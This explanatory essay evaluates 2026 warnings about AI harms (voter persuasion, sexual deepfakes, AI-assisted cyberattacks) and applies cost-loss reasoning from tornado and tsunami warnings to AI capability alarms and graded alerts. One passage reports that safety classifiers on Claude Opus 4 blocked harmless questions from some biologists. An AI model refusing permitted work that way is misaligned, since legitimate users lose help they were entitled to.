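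Together, the two experiments show that AI models could persuade voters, but that earlier forecasts overestimated how often a voter would have a long argument with one. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, doubts that this ability easily translates into influence, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that it has not done so at all.

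Tadepalli's flat "no" is a little too strong. If a chatbot with 10 million voting users shifted 1 per cent of them, it would move 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. Velez and colleagues cannot rule out such an effect, and election results would not reveal it. A company could also persuade its users openly, which would work better but be easier to notice and regulate.

### Sexual images made without consent

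In 2018 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron published one of the best-known early warnings about deepfakes. They expected forgers to sabotage elections. They also expected sexual exploitation, mostly of women, which was already visible. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice as many as in December 2018, and classed 96 per cent of them as non-consensual pornography.

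Later forecasts often emphasized other harms. In its January 2024 article, the World Economic Forum listed misinformation, job losses, military uses, cyberattacks and bias as risks of AI, but did not mention sexual images.

The images kept spreading, and the range of possible victims widened. Deeptrace had found mainly actresses and singers, because forgers then needed a lot of footage of a face. Once apps needed only a single photograph, anyone with a picture online was a possible target. The child-protection group Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in 2024, and about one in 17 said somebody had made a fake nude of them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, confirmed 1,286 AI-made videos of abuse in the first half of 2025, up from two in the first half of 2024. Part of that rise may come from better detection, but even if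 analysts had become ten times as good at finding such videos, the number of videos would have grown more than sixtyfold.

Chesney and Citron predicted the direction correctly, but nobody had made numerical forecasts to compare with these figures. Bengio and colleagues judge that the harm is well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Many victims never learn that an image of them exists, or never tell anyone.

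This harm grew faster than the attention it got because someone who can make these images needs little else to hurt a victim. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only one photograph and a few viewers, and the picture hurts her even if everyone knows it is fake, whereas a forger who wants to swing an election has to reach many people and change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor's distribution bottleneck hardly applies here, and they name these images as a real danger in the same essay where they play down election deepfakes.

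### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

The warnings about cyberattacks after Claude Mythos Preview's debut in April 2026 included rough dates, so they can be compared with later observations.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Warning or observation |
|---|---|---|
| Some weeks after April | AISI | Organisations will face tangible risks "in the coming months" |
| June | Five Eyes | AI will transform attack and defence in months, not years |
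| 3 November | NCSC | "Unprecedented rise" in incidents possible in the coming months |
| 24 November | NCSC | "Marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |
| 5 December | FBI | AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure since at least October |

The forecast appears to have been right. The Five Eyes agencies said the rise would come within months, and the NCSC says it began about three months later. But none of the agencies had said how large it would be, and the NCSC has not published a figure for the "marked" rise.

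A rise in attacks can also be slow to become visible. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly found flaws when the NCSC launched its annual report on 3 November. Three weeks later, the agency dated a rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Both statements may be true, because the later one concerned attacks on old weaknesses. But anyone judging the June warning in early November would probably have called it premature. Nathan Lambert, who saw little change in October after GLM-5.3's release, was writing between the start of the rise and the agency's report of it.

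In November the NCSC warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That forecast already looks too cautious, because Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported an FBI warning about campaigns that had been under way for about two months. The forecast remains open, though, because those campaigns were worldwide rather than British, and attackers can target a power company without damaging it.

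Whether new models caused the rise is harder to say. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, which came after the usual lag behind closed models, but as with Japan's breach reports, timing alone proves little. The NCSC has better evidence from organisations in several sectors, which told it that attackers had used "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds that security testers built to probe their clients' defences. Martin reported that the most prominent was called Artex.

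That is good evidence that AI agents carried out some of the attacks, but it does not show how many would have happened without them, or that a more capable model caused the rise. The NCSC attributed the lower costs to cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models, and noted that the tools gave attackers no new capability. A good, freely available scaffold could have produced much the same rise with the models of early summer. To separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, investigators would need to record which model and scaffold attackers used in each incident, then check whether attacks with GLM-5.3 grew faster than attacks with older models.

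### The outages of November 2026

Large computer systems began to fail eight days after the NCSC's warning of an unprecedented rise. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

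The outages therefore do not count as a prediction come true. But the Associated Press found a connection to AI that the warnings had left out. AI was finding software flaws much faster than before, and organisations were rushing to install patches, which can themselves cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched over a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Suppose that one patch in 10,000 causes a serious failure. An organisation that installs 100 patches a month then has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure each month, and one that installs 1,000 has a chance of nearly 10 per cent. Rushing also makes each patch riskier, because it leaves less time for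 testing.

SaferAI's formula for expected loss starts with the number of attackers, so it gives zero for this kind of harm. A fuller version would be

total expected loss = loss from attacks + loss from defensive work

Waiting to install a patch leaves more time for an attack, but installing it at once raises the chance of an outage. The NCSC's advice to patch within hours may still be right, but the estimate should include the added risk of outages. One confirmed case, at the NSA, shows that harm can happen this way, but it doesn't show how much of the damage in November did. Faulty updates also caused large outages long before AI was finding the flaws.

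### Why such forecasts are hard to score

Weather forecasters score themselves with simple rules. One of the most common, the Brier score, is

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who said 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and the lowest average over many forecasts wins.

Almost none of the warnings in these five cases can be used in that formula. The World Economic Forum wrote that misinformation "may" disrupt elections, which is compatible with any result. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls AI "highly likely" to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean roughly 80 to 90 per cent, but the report doesn't say how large an increase would make the forecast correct. A usable version might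 give an 85 per cent chance that reported break-ins in the last quarter of 2026 will be at least double those of a year earlier.

A forecast that harm will double also can't be checked without a starting figure. The NCSC's "marked rise" has no published starting figure, and the 3,000-fold growth in AI advertising began from almost nothing, so the large multiple is not very informative. When victims don't report a harm, as with sexual images, a forecast can come true without anyone being able to prove it. Breach reports make this less of a problem for cyberattacks.

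These five famous cases also cannot show how often such forecasts are right, because people remember them for being dramatic or for the dramatic events that followed. The errors go in both directions. In biology, one panel expected AI to take longer than it did to match a top virology team, and another overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Forecasts about political persuasion show roughly the same pattern.

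### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A warning may also change what happens. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, analyzes this effect mathematically and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a traffic app may forecast a clear road, which drivers then fill because of the forecast.

Suppose that a serious wave of cyberattacks has a 60 per cent chance of happening if nobody expects it, and that defenders work harder the more likely they think it is:

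chance of the wave = 60% − 0.5 × forecast

If the agency forecasts 60 per cent, defenders respond and the true chance drops to 30. If it then forecasts 30, defenders relax and the chance rises to 45. Repeated corrections settle at 40 per cent, the only forecast that matches the true chance after people react to it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast stable, and they proved that repeated updating reaches one if, among other conditions, the outcome is not too sensitive to the forecast. If defenders reacted twice as strongly, a forecast of 60 per cent would bring the chance down to zero and a forecast of zero would bring it back to 60, so the agency would alternate between the two and be wrong each time.

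The stable forecast of 40 per cent is accurate, but a higher one would have been safer. If the agency had announced 60 per cent, the chance of an attack would have been only 30 per cent. An agency that cares only about its accuracy would tolerate more attacks than one willing to look alarmist, at least until people stopped believing the alarmist agency.

A tsunami warning can reduce deaths by prompting people to leave, but it doesn't change how high the water rises. If a warning centre predicts two metres of water at Hilo, forecasters can check that prediction against the tide gauge whether or not anyone stayed behind. A warning about cyberattacks can change the attacks themselves. Defenders remove the flaws, but attackers read the same announcements and may move to other targets or try a tool they had not heard of, so the warning can raise the harm as well as lower it.

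### Telling a prevented harm from a false alarm

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, an effect called performativity, so a forecaster whose predicted attacks never happen can always claim that the warning prevented them. Someone who treats attacks as proof that a warning was right, and their absence as proof that it worked, can never learn that a warning was mistaken and will keep paying for precautions that do nothing.

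Probability theory sets a limit on the excuse. Suppose that before a quiet winter an analyst thinks it equally likely that the danger was real or imaginary. If it was real, defenders had a 30 per cent chance of suppressing it so well that nobody noticed a rise. If it was imaginary, the chance of a quiet winter was 95 per cent. Then

chance that the danger was real, given a quiet winter = (0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 24%

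The analyst is half as confident after a winter without the predicted harm. Prevention may still explain its absence, but anyone who claims this has to show that the response was strong enough to make that outcome likely.

Attempted attacks are better evidence of whether a warning was right than successful ones, because defenders may have blocked the attacks. Logs and decoy systems should record many more failed attempts if that happened, and nothing unusual if the danger was imaginary. Decoys that run old, unpatched software are particularly useful because the warning has not made them harder to break into.

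Researchers can also compare organisations that acted on a warning with those that ignored it:

effect of acting = (change in break-ins among those who ignored it) − (change among those who acted)

If break-ins rose only among organisations that ignored the warning, the warning was probably justified. If break-ins rose in neither group and attempts stayed flat, it was probably a false alarm. This comparison can make acting on the warning look more effective than it was, because organisations that patch quickly tend to be better run in other ways, and attackers who give up on a protected target may move to an unprotected one.

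The Five Eyes alert of June 2026 would be a good subject for such a study. The attacks that followed the summer's record patching exploited weaknesses that were already known. The new patches may have stopped attackers from using the newly found flaws, or attackers may never have needed those flaws because so many organisations had left older ones unfixed. Data on how often attackers tried and failed to exploit the newly patched flaws could show which explanation is right.

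Forecasters could make it easier to judge how many attacks a precaution prevented by publishing conditional forecasts in advance. An agency could estimate the number of attacks if most organisations patch within a week and the number if they carry on as before, along with how many attempts it expects in each case. Afterwards it would score the estimate whose condition was met. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview had no such pair of forecasts, so nobody can say with much confidence how many attacks it prevented.

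## When to raise the alarm: false alarms and missed events

Officials have to decide whether to raise an alarm before anyone can check the forecast. They can make two errors: warning of an event that doesn't happen (a false alarm) or failing to warn of one that does (a missed event). For a given forecast, lowering the threshold for a warning reduces missed events but increases false alarms. Only better information can reduce both.

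Weather services measure these errors with two ratios:

false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ all alarms

detection rate = events preceded by an alarm ÷ all events

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms and that forecasters warn of about seven in ten tornadoes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters have raised their threshold for warning without becoming more skilful. They now issue fewer false alarms, but they miss more tornadoes and give residents less time to take cover.

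*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) used a road-salting game that shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed events. Salting a town's roads costs $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night costs $5,000. The game uses forecasts from two cities in Washington State, and the temperature falls to freezing on 18 of its 60 nights. The table shows the results of salting whenever the forecast chance of freezing reaches a fixed threshold.

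| Threshold | Nights salted | False alarms | Freezes missed | False alarm ratio | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 68% | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 64% | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 53% | $70,000 |

The player with the fewest false alarms loses the most money. The cheapest threshold is 20 per cent, which equals the cost of salting divided by the penalty for not salting.

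### The cost-loss rule

That match is no accident. Let p be the probability of the event, C the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would avoid. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, while acting costs C whatever happens. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C ÷ L

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this cost-loss rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. A false alarm costs $60 if six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a missed wolf costs $600 if it kills three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should therefore call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, even though up to nine in ten of his calls could then be false. So a high false alarm ratio doesn't prove that a warning system is badly run.

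The same calculation can be applied to Hawaii's tsunami evacuations. According to Bernard and Titov, about 75 per cent of evacuations under the older Pacific system were for waves that did not cause flooding. In 1986 officials evacuated Waikiki and sent all state employees home, which gridlocked traffic inside the evacuation zones. The waves arrived on time but caused no flooding. The state put the cost at about $41 million. The Associated Press' *False Alarms Plague Pacific Tsunami System* gives an estimate of $30 million for another unnecessary evacuation in 1994.

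If one alarm in four is right, an evacuation at the 1986 cost pays when

loss avoided > $41 million ÷ 0.25 = $164 million

The United States values preventing one death at $12.5 million, so the break-even point is about 13 lives. If the $41 million is in 1986 prices, inflation has since roughly tripled it, and the break-even point is closer to 40 lives. Wiens, an editor at the Hawaii news site Civil Beat, writes that the 1946 tsunami killed 173 people and the 1960 tsunami killed 61 in Hilo. Preventing either toll would have justified the cost of evacuating even if only one evacuation in four was needed, provided that people left. In 1960 many stayed after a series of warnings that seem to have confused them.

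The rule applies to each decision, not to the average. Suppose officials evacuate four times, when the chances of flooding are 70, 20, 6 and 4 per cent. On average, one of these alarms will be right, which matches the old record of 75 per cent false alarms. If each evacuation costs $41 million and would avoid a $500 million loss if a flood came, the threshold is 8.2 per cent. Only the evacuations at 70 and 20 per cent were good decisions, although the four together saved money. An official who knows only the 75 per cent figure cannot tell which evacuations are worthwhile. The deep-ocean sensors helped in November 2003 because they measured the wave that was coming that night.

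When a miss can kill many people, the rule allows many false alarms. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) tests an eruption forecast on past data from Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014. The forecast would have raised 40 false alarms and still cut losses by about 90 per cent. This implies that each false alarm, which mostly meant closing trails, cost about one four-hundredth as much as the eruption. The test overstates the forecast's value, because it covers a single eruption and the researchers chose the best threshold in hindsight. They also assumed that everybody obeys every alarm.

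### Whether people stop listening

Roulston and Smith worked out what happens if people don't obey. In their simplest version, the share of people who respond equals the threshold, so a centre that warns at 20 per cent gets a 20 per cent response. If all forecast probabilities are equally common and acting costs almost nothing, then

loss avoided is proportional to threshold × (1 − threshold²)

The saving is greatest at a threshold of about 58 per cent, although under the ordinary rule the centre would warn at almost any probability. The UK's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60 per cent, for its early warnings of severe weather. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. When confident forecasts are rare and people respond only to near-certainty, Roulston and Smith find that adjusting the threshold saves less than 5 per cent. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how strongly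 false alarms affect behaviour, which researchers disagree about.

The most worrying evidence comes from tornado deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for differences such as the storms' strength and the length of warning. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. False alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size, so forecasters could not save lives simply by trading longer lead times for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. However, the study counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

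In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people, within a month of a real event, what they had done. Those in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. By their estimate, a ratio ten percentage points higher cuts the odds of taking action by about 18 per cent. Yet the same people had hardly noticed the false alarms. Nearly 65 per cent rated them 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although most areas had ratios above 50 per cent. It is hard to see how false alarms can deter people who do not notice them, and Trainor and colleagues themselves urge caution.

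A larger study found no such effect. Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and matched them to five years of local warnings. The county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. But the average ratio in these counties was about 87 per cent, and some 30 per cent of the participants lived where every warning had been false. Because nearly everyone in the study had experienced many false alarms, it was poorly suited to detecting the effect of having fewer.

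An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researcher decides who gets the false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the road-salting game for small cash prizes and analysed 354 students' results. A computer advised most players when to salt, using one of the four thresholds in the table. Some of these players also saw the probability of freezing.

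Players who got the most false alarms followed the advice less, trusted it less and made worse decisions, but lowering the false alarm ratio from 64 to 60 per cent made no significant difference. Showing players the probability helped much more. At the 20 per cent threshold, it cut the average expected cost of a night's decision from $1,050 to $991. Perfect play would have cost $920, so the probability alone removed almost half of the avoidable cost. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes the researchers calling false alarms a possible "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings. The stakes were a few dollars, and the false alarm ratios ran only from 53 to 68 per cent, so we can't tell from the experiment what a run of ten false evacuations would do.

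Seeing a probability can also lead people to make worse decisions. In earlier rounds of the game, LeClerc found that when the chance of freezing was about 17 to 23 per cent, players who saw that figure salted less often than players who were given only a temperature. Salting was the right choice at those odds, but a one-in-five chance seemed too small to the players to act on. Any warning that gives the probability of an unlikely disaster could have the same problem.

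False alarms probably make some people less responsive, but the effect looks modest and inconsistent. People also forgive false alarms they understand. LeClerc cites an analysis of hurricanes which found that most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again.

### One island chain, one siren

The tsunami of July 2025 tested how Hawaii responds when it has a good forecast. The Honolulu centre issued its warning at 2:43 pm. The state sounded its sirens within half an hour and then every hour until 6:45 pm. Offices closed, hospitals cancelled operations and airlines cancelled flights. Cruise ships left without hundreds of their passengers, and traffic came to a standstill across Oahu. The sea flooded some car parks and marinas on northern shores. The centre lowered its warning to an advisory at about 10:38 pm.

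Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, argued that the forecast was accurate but the alarm was too broad. He said the centre had identified north- and west-facing harbours as the most likely to be affected, yet civil defence officials kept the same sirens and evacuations going on every coast, including southern shores where no tsunami was discernible. He wanted officials to sound sirens by zone and tell people sooner when the risk fell, because residents who learn to expect little from warnings may not evacuate when a larger wave comes.

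A reader commented on his article that tsunamis wrap around islands, and that there are well-documented cases of waves from the north reaching Hawaii's southern shores. Bays and headlands can also make the water much higher in one place than a few miles away. Ocean buoys cannot measure these local differences, so the reader thought evacuation was necessary everywhere. The repeated sirens also reached divers and people with poor phone reception.

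The reply is right about the physics, but it does not show that every shore faced the same risk. Forecasters can simulate a wave bending around an island, and the cost-loss rule can justify an alarm on one side of the island but not the other. One quiet evening on the southern shores doesn't prove they were safe, either. Businger's case is strongest for the hours after the centre had a detailed forecast, when officials could have kept people out of southern harbours without evacuating the streets behind them. In the first hour, when the forecast was still changing, a statewide alarm was easier to defend.

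Whether the July 2025 alarm was false depends on the area considered. Hawaii as a whole had some flooding, so the alarm was right by Bernard and Titov's definition, but it was false for someone who sat in traffic on the south side of Oahu. Wiens, writing that week, rejected the term "false alarm" because the experts had warned of a real danger that turned out milder than the worst case.

California had a similar problem because the alert zones there are coarse, which can cause false alarms even when the forecast is good. Dengler (2025), in *The Kamchatka tsunami from a U.S. perspective*, explains that the centres must give one alert level to the whole coast between two fixed "breakpoints". The models predicted waves of up to five feet at Trinidad, north of Humboldt Bay, so everyone as far south as Cape Mendocino got a warning, although most of that coast could expect a foot or less. Phones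 across two counties displayed "You are in danger." Tourists fled an inland part of the town of Arcata, and their cars slowed responders on the way to a road accident.

### Three alarms about AI

An AI company also raises an alarm when it restricts a model or adds safeguards, because it accepts a definite loss now to avoid a possible one later.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 protections, which were stricter than any it had used before. They were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to get or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 was such a model. But Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different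 from anything they had tried. Anthropic used the protections because it could not rule out the danger and wanted to practise using them before it needed them.

The alarm led Anthropic to use classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous ones, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal. It paid for these measures and for the extra computing, which it called moderate. The classifiers also blocked harmless questions from some biologists and other legitimate users. Everyone else could use the model as usual, so raising the alarm had few drawbacks.

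The alarm over Opus 4 could also, in principle, be shown false. Anthropic wrote that it might remove the protections if further tests put the model below the threshold. Those tests would show only whether the model had the ability, since years without an attack would fit both a harmless model and good safeguards. Anthropic gave no date for a decision, and a company that can leave a precaution "provisional" indefinitely never has to find out whether it was needed. A reader of a critical post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, commented that they were unsure how a model that had reached the level differed from one treated as if it had. Active Site's laboratory trial that summer was the closest thing to an outside check, but its result was too uncertain to settle the matter.

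**Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026.** This time Anthropic kept the model off general sale, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). The evidence was much stronger than for Opus 4. Anthropic published a 244-page document on the model, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. AISI's tests confirmed that the model was unusually good at cyberattacks.

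Because of the alarm, Anthropic gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic gave up revenue from general sales but still earned some, because Google Cloud offered the model to selected customers. Defenders outside the group did not have the best tool for finding flaws in their own software. Software teams everywhere had to handle the large number of patches.

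The restriction did not last long. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic put a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, on general sale on 1 September with safeguards that block risky cyber requests or route them to other models. Anthropic reserved a version with looser safeguards for vetted organisations. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for a few days.

That open-weight release is the closest anyone has come to testing whether the alarm was justified. If a model like Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release to the public in April, a rough equivalent without effective safeguards should have done visible harm in the autumn. AI-assisted attacks rose from September onward, but at the end of October Nathan Lambert still saw little change. Defenders had also had almost five months to prepare, so even an autumn without visible harm would not have shown that a general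 release in April would have been safe.

**GPT-6 Astra, autumn 2026.** OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks, and AISI later found that its own results on the Zero Energy network supported that rating. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying on safeguards to stop misuse. It paid for the safeguards and kept the income, but much of the remaining burden fell on organisations that had no say in the decision and now have to patch faster and take systems offline.

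This alarm has the clearest definition of the three, so it should be the easiest to check. Testers could build several networks that independent experts agree are well defended, have staff monitor them, and see whether the model gets in. A successful break-in would confirm the rating, but a failure would only weaken the case for it, so a company that raises a capability alarm takes little risk of being proved wrong.

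### Why the rule is harder to use for AI

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and forecasters usually start from how often the event has happened before. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) scores epidemic forecasts by comparing the cost of acting on them with the cost of acting on historical frequencies alone. A forecast that does worse than the historical frequencies gets a negative score. Alarms about AI capabilities have no such history. Even if all three of these alarms had passed without a disaster, the record would be statistically compatible with a disaster rate of up to 63 per cent per alarm.

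Huge potential losses make this worse. If safeguards against biological misuse cost $100 million a year and avoided half of the $100 billion in yearly harm that Righetti estimated, the threshold would be 0.2 per cent. Hardly anyone could honestly claim to be more than 99.8 per cent sure that a leading model is safe. The rule therefore supports the safeguards, as it did for Opus 4, but it would support almost any other precaution at that price. To choose between precautions, a developer also needs an estimate of how much harm each would prevent.

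A developer also has an option that no tsunami centre has, which is to stop the source event from reaching anyone. Withholding a model protects people only until a rival matches it:

loss avoided by withholding = harm per month × months until a rival catches up

If releasing a model without restrictions would cause $200 million of harm a month and a similar open-weight model arrives in five months, withholding the first model avoids at most $1 billion of harm, unless defenders use the time to fix flaws permanently, in which case it may avoid more. Withholding avoids much less if a competitor releases a similar model next week, and every company can use that possibility to justify releasing its own.

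The company that decides whether to release a model also profits from releasing it. Suppose that withholding a model would cost its developer $500 million and would spare the world $10 billion in losses if the model would otherwise cause a disaster. For society, the threshold for withholding it is a 5 per cent chance of disaster. If lawsuits and lost customers would make the developer bear only 5 per cent of the damage, its own avoidable loss is $500 million, and its threshold is 100 per cent. A developer that followed its own interest would release the model unless disaster was certain. Ardid and colleagues describe a milder form of this conflict at the New Zealand volcano Whakaari, where tour operators lose money from closures while visitors face most of the danger from a missed eruption. Those operators do not monitor the volcano themselves, whereas AI developers assess the danger of their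 own models.

A company can also profit from raising an alarm, because the alarm advertises how powerful its model is and an inexpensive precaution makes the company look responsible. These motives don't prove that a given alarm is wrong, but they are reasons for someone who doesn't sell the model to check the alarm.

Tsunami alarms are also short. Hawaii's warning in July 2025 lasted about eight hours, whereas a dangerous open-weight model can stay in use for years. An alarm that costs $10 million a month costs $240 million over two years. If the disaster would cost $2 billion, keeping the alarm going makes sense only while the monthly chance of disaster without the precautions is above 0.5 per cent. Someone therefore has to keep estimating that chance long after news coverage has faded.

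### Whether graded alerts would help

Tsunami centres use several levels of alert rather than choosing only between silence and evacuation. Under a watch, people are only asked to wait for news. An advisory covers beaches and harbours, and under a warning people are told to leave the flood zone. Each level has a different cost, so each has its own threshold. If clearing the harbours costs $1 million and would save $50 million, it is worth doing once the chance of a tsunami reaches 2 per cent, while the threshold for the evacuation in the earlier example is 8.2 per cent.

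An alert below the warning level can still prompt people to act. On the evening of the Kamchatka tsunami, Crescent City in California was under an advisory for about two hours, with no sirens or phone alerts. The harbour contacted boat owners, and about 70 per cent of the fishing fleet had left by the time the advisory became a warning, according to Dengler.

A similar scheme for AI might look like this:

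| Level | What would trigger it | What people would do | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Testers cannot rule out a dangerous capability | The developer adds safeguards and finishes testing | A clear test result; after a fixed deadline the level rises |
| Advisory | Testers confirm the capability, but only vetted users have it | Owners of the most exposed systems repair them | The repairs are finished, or wider access raises the level |
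| Warning | Anyone can use the capability without effective safeguards, or attacks jump | All organisations at risk patch urgently and disconnect what they can | Attacks stay below a set level for three months |

Opus 4 would have started under a watch with a deadline, though Anthropic did not set one. Mythos Preview would have had an advisory, which GLM-5.3's release would have raised to a warning at the end of August. This would have given defenders about two months before the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but for most of that time the warning would have looked false to people like Lambert. GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels, because paying customers can use it but it is unclear whether its safeguards will hold. Whoever ran the scheme would have to measure how often attackers get past those safeguards.

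Ending an alert is harder than starting one. A downloaded model stays in use, but the emergency can pass once defenders have fixed the flaws it exploits and quick patching has become routine. Volcano forecasting has a usable rule for ending alerts. Ardid and colleagues keep an alert active until the forecast has stayed below the threshold for several days in a row, so that it does not switch on and off repeatedly. With a five-day hold, their system would have been on alert at Whakaari for 118 of 1,645 days, including before the fatal eruption of December 2019. A similar rule for cyberattacks could use monthly counts of break-ins, if victims report them consistently.

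The levels would also need narrow zones. An alert for every organisation in a country to act at once resembles Hawaii's statewide siren, and a small firm with no exposed systems will soon learn to ignore such alerts. A warning for owners of one kind of firewall, or for hospitals that use a particular supplier, would cost less and be easier to check afterwards. More levels and zones can confuse people, as in July 2025, when some Californians could not tell whether they were under a warning. This should matter less for cyberattacks, because most of the people who must act are technical staff.

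Fire-danger ratings may be a better model than tsunami alerts for dangers that last for years. Ardid and colleagues point out that these ratings encourage people to take more care without implying that a fire is about to start, so a day without a fire does not make the rating wrong. A cyber rating could similarly rise and fall as attackers gain tools and defenders repair their systems. A rating for biological weapons would have almost no incidents to count, so it could fall only if better laboratory trials showed that the models give little help, or if controls on synthetic DNA made that help much harder to use.
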